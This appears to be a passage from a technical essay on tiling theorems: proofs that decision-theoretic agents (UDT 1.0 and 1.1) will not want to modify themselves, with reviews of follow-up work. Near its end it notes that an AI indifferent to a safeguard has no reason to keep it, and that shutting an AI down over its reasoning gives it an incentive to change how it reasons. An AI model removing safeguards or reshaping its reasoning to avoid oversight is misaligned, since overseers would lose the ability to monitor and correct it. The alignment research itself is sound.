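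The model also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignore updateless reasoning, so they would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The model doesn't cover self-fulfilling prophecies, where an inductor's prediction affects whether it comes true. It deals only with which goals to give an AI, not with whether training will produce an AI that has them.

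## Proofs that an agent will not want to modify itself

In counterfactual mugging, a predecessor and its successor agree about every fact but disagree about whether to pay, so the predecessor has a reason to rewrite the successor. Demski and colleagues look for decision rules that never give an agent such a reason. They sketch proofs of three theorems about agents that maximize expected utility. These agents don't need to prove that their successors' actions are safe, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

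The theorems are about whole designs because a single feature is unlikely to tile by itself. A safety rule lasts only as long as the reasoning that leads the agent to keep it, so the reasoning must tile too.

### Rewiring and pretending to rewire

In the model, an agent can receive different observations, which include anything it remembers, and each observation has its own list of available actions. A policy π assigns an action π(o) to every observation o. The agent's actual policy is π*.

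Suppose a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will turn left at the next junction. Demski and colleagues give every self-modifying action like this a double that looks the same to an observer but modifies nothing. Here, the double is pretending to solder. The effective policy, written eff(π), replaces each self-modifying action with its double and includes the responses that the modification would have forced. Under the effective policy, the robot pretends to solder and then turns left. If a forced response is itself self-modifying, we repeat the replacement until no self-modification remains. The model excludes cases where this would never end or where the result would depend on the order of the replacements.

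Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent keeps using its prior, the credences it had before observing anything, and asks how it would have wanted to respond to the current observation. Most agents instead update their credences on what they observe and then pick the best action. E(o: a) is the expected utility, calculated with the prior, given that the agent responds to observation o with action a. In Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, π*(o) is the action a with the highest E(o: a).

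The agent keeps using its prior, so it pays in counterfactual mugging even after the coin lands heads. The predecessor and successor judge every option by the same prior, so new evidence can't make them disagree about which option is best. But this also limits what we can learn about self-trust from the theorems, because the successor in these proofs doesn't have better credences than its predecessor and hasn't thought for longer.

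### Red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of Dai's problems, an agent presses either a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise.

Let q be the agent's credence that its other press will be green. The expected payoff is 10q dollars for pressing green and 5(1 − q) dollars for pressing red, so the agent prefers red when q is below 1/3. If q is 0.1, the agent expects $4.50 from red and $1 from green. It presses red both times and gets $5, though pressing green both times would have earned $10. If the two rounds looked identical to the agent, a single choice would determine both presses, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

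In 2010 Dai fixed this by having the agent choose its whole policy at once. E(π) is the agent's expected utility if it follows policy π. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses the policy π* with the highest E(π). "Green both times" is worth $10 and "red both times" is worth $5, so the agent picks green whatever it expected beforehand.

### Choosing everything at once

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, called Policy Fairness:

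if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(π₁) = E(π₂)

Under this assumption, the environment rewards or punishes an agent only for what it does, not for how it decides what to do. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++. The proofs need some assumption like this, because an environment could otherwise reward agents for rewriting themselves.

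**Theorem 1.** Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

In the proof, every self-modifying policy π has an effective version, eff(π), that contains no self-modification and leads to the same behaviour. By Policy Fairness the two policies are equally good, so the agent can always do as well as π without self-modification.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because it requires no trust. A single calculation settles every response in advance, so later selves have no decisions to make. No real agent could do this calculation. With two possible actions for each of 300 observations, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ policies, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. By Vinge's principle, a useful theorem has to allow for a successor that does new reasoning when it has to act.

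### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0 does leave later choices for later, but it can get stuck on red. An agent stuck on red would like to rewrite itself to coordinate better, so any theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude such traps. The second theorem does so with an assumption called Policy Coordination:

if E(π) ≥ E(π*), then E(o: π(o)) ≥ E(o: π*(o)) for every observation o

In words, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers it alone. The agent with a q of 0.1 violates this condition because a single press of green looks worse to it than a single press of red, even though "green both times" is the better policy.

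**Theorem 2.** Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

Suppose that on observing o, the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action m to every alternative, so that π*(o) = m. By Policy Fairness, eff(π*) is as good as π*. By Policy Coordination, the response to o in eff(π*) must then look at least as good as m. But that response isn't self-modifying, so it differs from m, and the agent therefore doesn't strictly prefer m to every alternative.

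The proof is valid, but it depends almost entirely on Policy Coordination, the assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They wanted the agent to reach that belief by reasoning about how it makes decisions.

### The third theorem

Suppose the agent observes o and considers a self-modifying action m, which would force it to respond to some other observation s with action b. Call the harmless double of m "fake m". The proof uses two descriptions of the agent's response to s:

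- PAIR is whichever response to s belongs to the best pair of responses to o and s, where the response to o isn't self-modifying.
- SOLO is whichever response to s looks best by itself, meaning the action c with the highest E(s: c).

The agent can reason about "whatever SOLO turns out to be" without knowing which action that is. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces isn't itself self-modifying.
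- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** E(o: m) = E(o: fake m, s: b). Rewiring yourself to turn left is worth the same as pretending to, given that you will turn left anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The best the agent expects from choosing a response to o, given only that its response to s will be PAIR, is at least what it expects from the best specific pair. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.)
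- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that PAIR and SOLO are the same action.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that its response to s will be SOLO.

**Theorem 3.** Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

In the proof, a is any response to o that isn't self-modifying, c is any response to s, and "max" means the highest value over the variables after it.

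1. E(o: m) = E(o: fake m, s: b), by Fine-Grained Fairness. Limited Self-Modification lets us describe the effect of m by the single response b.
2. This is at most max over a of E(o: a, s: b), because fake m is one of the actions that a can be.
3. This is at most max over a and c of E(o: a, s: c), because b is one of the actions that c can be.
4. This is at most max over a of E(o: a, s: PAIR), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
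5. This equals max over a of E(o: a, s: SOLO), by Action Coordination.
6. This equals max over a of E(o: a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will do SOLO, so supposing it adds nothing.

So m is worth no more than the best action that leaves the agent alone.

The button example shows where the proof can fail. Suppose the agent can press green in the first round and rewire itself to press green in the second. By line 1, this is worth $10. PAIR is green, but SOLO is red for an agent that expects to press red, so line 5 fails. The proof should fail here, because the agent would gain by rewiring itself. If its credence in green is above 1/3, SOLO is also green, and line 5 no longer fails for this reason.

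An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix, required that an agent's best response to one observation never change when it learns how it will respond to another. That excludes the button example, since anyone who knows they will press red in one round should press red in the other. It would also exclude most ordinary plans. For example, whether to buy a return ticket depends on how you plan to get home. The final version requires only that the response that looks best on its own also be part of the best pair of responses.

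### Knowing how good a move will be

The weakest point is line 4. Suppose tomorrow the agent will take either the left road, which it values at 0.8, or the right road, which it values at 0.3. It will pick whichever it values more, so it will go left. But it can't introspect perfectly, and today it has only a 50% credence that it will calculate that the left road is better. If it treats this uncertainty as irrelevant to the roads' values, it values the policy "I'll take whichever road I calculate is better" at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. It values forcing itself to go left at 0.8, so it prefers to rewrite itself, although the rewrite wouldn't change where it goes.

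Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to value its unknown choice at 0.8 or more. The agent has to know both that it will pick the option it values most and how much it values that option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call it almost a violation of Vinge's principle, since the agent doesn't have to predict its successor's choice but has to estimate the value of that choice as well as if it could predict it.

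The inequality sets only a lower bound on how highly the agent values its unknown choice, so overestimates are allowed. An agent that values that choice at 0.95 will also choose not to modify itself. The theorem therefore applies both to agents that overestimate their future choices and to agents that value them accurately. It explains why these agents don't modify themselves, but it doesn't show that they are right not to.

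An agent with unlimited reasoning power would easily satisfy the assumption, because it would know that its calculation favours the left road. But it would then also know what it is going to do, so it would have no later choice left to trust. Also, UDT 1.0 evaluates each action by supposing that the agent takes it, and ordinary probability theory doesn't define expectations given something the agent is certain won't happen. The theorem requires an agent that knows the values of its options perfectly but doesn't know which one it will pick.

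The proof also puts expectations inside other expectations, so the agent needs credences about its own credences. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 draft on probabilistic truth predicates for this, but no program can compute the probabilities in that draft. Such an agent is also certain of its own credences only to within a margin, so it may not know which of two nearly equal options it will pick.

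### Treating thought as observation

A more realistic theorem would replace the ideal prior with something like a logical inductor. But the agent shouldn't follow every commitment that an inductor's poor early credences recommend. The expected utility of a choice is the sum, over possible observations, of each observation's probability times the expected utility if it occurs. If the choice affects the expected utility under only one observation, and doesn't affect any of the probabilities, then the best choice by the prior is also the best choice after updating on that observation. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had updated in all such cases, but they don't yet know how to achieve this for updates that come from thinking.

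Part of the difficulty is that it isn't clear what an agent observes when it only thinks. One proposal is that it observes its complete list of credences, so that a policy assigns an action to each possible list. But on any given day an inductor has assigned credences to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating all of those credences is much longer than any sentence on the list. The inductor has no useful credence for such a long sentence, so it can't weigh the belief states it might reach.

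Sam Eisenstat's unpublished proposal, Bayesian logical induction, fills this gap. It keeps the inductor's prices for short sentences, apart from some rounding, and sets credences about long ones by rule. One rule imposes credence reflection by definition. If Q is a possible list of prices for a later day, then today's credence in A, given that the prices that day will be Q, is the price Q assigns to A. Another rule makes today's credence in A equal to the average of tomorrow's possible prices for A, weighted by the probability of each list. The change from one day's prices to the next then counts as conditioning on the new list, so thinking is treated as a kind of observation.

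The rules are weak enough that a reasoner can satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It then gives probability 0 to every price change that actually occurs, and its credences about short sentences will probably contradict this certainty. Imposing reflection also causes problems with self-referential sentences. Let B be equivalent to "tomorrow's price of B will be below 50 cents". If tomorrow's list prices B at 50.01 cents, B is false, but the rule still sets today's credence in B, given that list, at 0.5001.

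Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would be enough to adapt UDT 1.0. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and a reasoner that believes a general claim should believe its instances, even very long ones. They haven't proved a tiling theorem on this basis. In *Coherent Care*, which appeared by March 2026, Demski was still trying to narrow down the next theorem to an achievable step. He also acknowledges a drawback of UDT: somebody has to supply the prior and decide which mathematical truths it should contain.

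### Copying a better program's next move

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a 2018 forum post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, takes an earlier approach that does not use UDT. In it, an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses both an action and the program that will make the next choice. Diffractor argues that under four assumptions the agent will keep choosing successors that maximize expected utility, as long as it breaks ties in their favour.

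One assumption, which closely resembles Faith in Joint Argmax, is that if the agent will in fact take action 4, it must assign the same value to "I take an action" as to "I take action 4". The post gives a reason to expect this from a logical inductor. If the inductor kept pricing the unknown choice at 0.55 and the left road at 0.8, a trader could buy the first, sell the second and profit each time the agent went left. So the inductor should eventually value its own choices correctly.

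Causal decision theory can violate this assumption. Suppose an agent bets on heads or tails against a predictor that always guesses its choice correctly. The agent treats the guess as independent of its choice, so it may value heads and tails at 0.5 each. But it has learned that it always loses, so it values "I make a choice" at 0.

The environment must also be fair, and the agent must be able to compute what any rival program would do next. The post illustrates the second requirement with an environment that rewards performing the hamster dance. The agent isn't sure of the steps, but another program contains them. If the agent can compute that program's next move, it can copy the move without modifying itself. Otherwise, it has a reason to hand over control, even though the environment is fair. This is a severe restriction for an agent considering a more capable successor, because the agent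 can't compute that successor's moves.

The fourth assumption, conditional future-trust, caused a dispute in the comments. It requires the agent's current estimate of its utility, given a claim φ, to equal the value it expects, given φ, for its later estimate. This doesn't hold in general. Suppose φ is "it will rain on Sunday", and a bet pays 1 unit if φ is true. Given φ, the bet is worth 1. But if the agent will still think on Saturday that rain is 50% likely, its estimate then will be 0.5, and supposing φ today doesn't change that.

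Diffractor thought the assumption was plausible for logical inductors when the later self is guaranteed to be certain of φ exactly if φ is true. A commenter replied that inductors don't give every true sentence probability 1, even in the limit, since some true sentences are undecidable. Diffractor answered that φ is a claim about the agent's next action, which the later self will have seen. The commenter pointed out that the proof then needs φ to be settled by that day. Diffractor agreed, and admitted to being less confident in conditional future-trust than before.

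The commenter was right about the general claim, but Diffractor's restriction answers the objection about undecidable sentences. The self-trust theorems for logical inductors seem to support a version of the assumption for claims that will be settled in time. But if φ is an action the agent almost never takes, the error those theorems allow could be large enough to make the estimate useless.

An agent could keep every action reasonably likely by occasionally acting at random, which researchers call exploration. The conditional estimates in Diffractor's post need exploration to be meaningful, but the proof relies on the later self always picking the best action, which an exploring agent doesn't do.

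### An error that vanishes on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) is the most direct attempt to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax. It is unsigned, but the author is very probably Eduard Kapelko. It appeared on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who lists a paper on trying to remove deception from a language model by ablation, which matches *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025).

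The text starts by supposing that the agent may undervalue its unknown choice by up to ε. Line 4 of the proof of Theorem 3 then holds with ε added, and the other lines don't change, so the agent values modifying itself at most ε more than not doing so. This is correct, and it shows that small errors do limited damage. In the example of the two roads, the agent undervalued its unknown choice by 0.25, which is exactly how much it expected to gain by forcing itself to go left.

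The rest of the argument is meant to show that the shortfall disappears with experience. It uses a theory of bounded rationality that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023, in which an agent faces repeated decisions and tests hypotheses about which option to choose and how much reward it will bring. The conclusion is that the average shortfall over all rounds so far tends to zero.

An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it keeps making large errors forever. Suppose the agent undervalues its choice by 1 unit in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. By round 1,000,000 this has happened seven times, and the average shortfall is 0.000007 units. But in each of those seven rounds the agent would have wanted to rewrite itself, and a single rewrite could change it permanently.

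Several of the main theorems in *Tiling Without Omniscience* also assume that the action with the highest true value does not modify the agent. This is very close to what a tiling theorem is supposed to prove. Given that assumption, all that remains is to show that the agent's estimates approach the true values.

One later theorem doesn't need this assumption. It requires a problem that repeats without changing, and an agent that tries every pair of actions infinitely often, but in a share of the rounds that shrinks to zero. By the fairness assumption, rewiring yourself to take an action is as good as pretending to rewire yourself and then taking that action, and the agent has already tried that pair. It has learned which pair is best and nearly always picks it, so on average it has almost nothing to gain from rewiring itself. The exploration that undermined the 2018 proof doesn't undermine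 this one, because it happens in so few of the rounds.

This argument looks sound in outline, and the agent can test what a permanent rewrite would do without making it. But the argument avoids most of what made the problem hard. The agent picks its two actions together from a table of pairs, so it resembles UDT 1.1 more than UDT 1.0. It trusts its later choice because it has seen how every combination turns out, which would require it to keep trying the disastrous combinations. The text also evaluates the successor's choices using the agent's credences in the current round, so the agent never has to decide whether to rely on its future credences. The text leaves open the case of a successor with its own separate inductor.

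### What an agent with no strict preference might still do

Theorem 3 shows that the agent never thinks a rewrite is better than every alternative, but it can still think a rewrite is equally good. A robot that is sure it will turn left values rewiring itself to turn left exactly as much as pretending to rewire itself, and UDT 1.0 doesn't determine which it will do. Ties like this are common in the model because they occur whenever a rewrite forces something the agent was going to do anyway. Similarly, an agent that is certain a safeguard will never affect the outcome has no reason to remove or keep it.

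In practice, small differences in resource use would break these ties. The AI with the deduction engine would save energy by replacing the engine with a more efficient program that makes the same choices. Policy Fairness excludes such cases by assuming that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same utility. So the theorems apply to that AI only if the energy it uses to think doesn't affect its utility.

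Limited Self-Modification also excludes cases where an agent would gain only by changing several of its later actions at once. Suppose there are three rounds of buttons, with $10 for pressing green every time, $5 for pressing red every time and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects to press red throughout would earn nothing by pressing green now and forcing green in one later round, because it would still press red in the other. If it could force both later presses, it would earn $10 instead of $5. Real agents will have options like this, because rewriting a program usually changes its responses to a huge number of situations. The model also leaves out rewrites that check the current policy and change it accordingly. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax the limit considerably, though not remove it.

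None of the three theorems covers unfair environments. In *Coherent Care*, a decision problem may depend on what an agent's decision procedure would choose in any number of situations, but not on the source code itself. Demski also considers it unfair to give an agent a false description of its situation. In a standard example, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, so smokers are more likely to have the gene. An agent that follows causal decision theory will smoke whether or not it has the gene, so these statistics don't apply to it. If we told the agent that they did, we shouldn't blame it for choosing badly.

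Real environments often respond to how an agent thinks. A developer might read an AI's reasoning and shut it down for considering certain plans, even if it never acts on them. Shutting it down may be a sensible precaution, but it is unfair in the sense of these theorems, and it gives the AI an incentive to change how it reasons.
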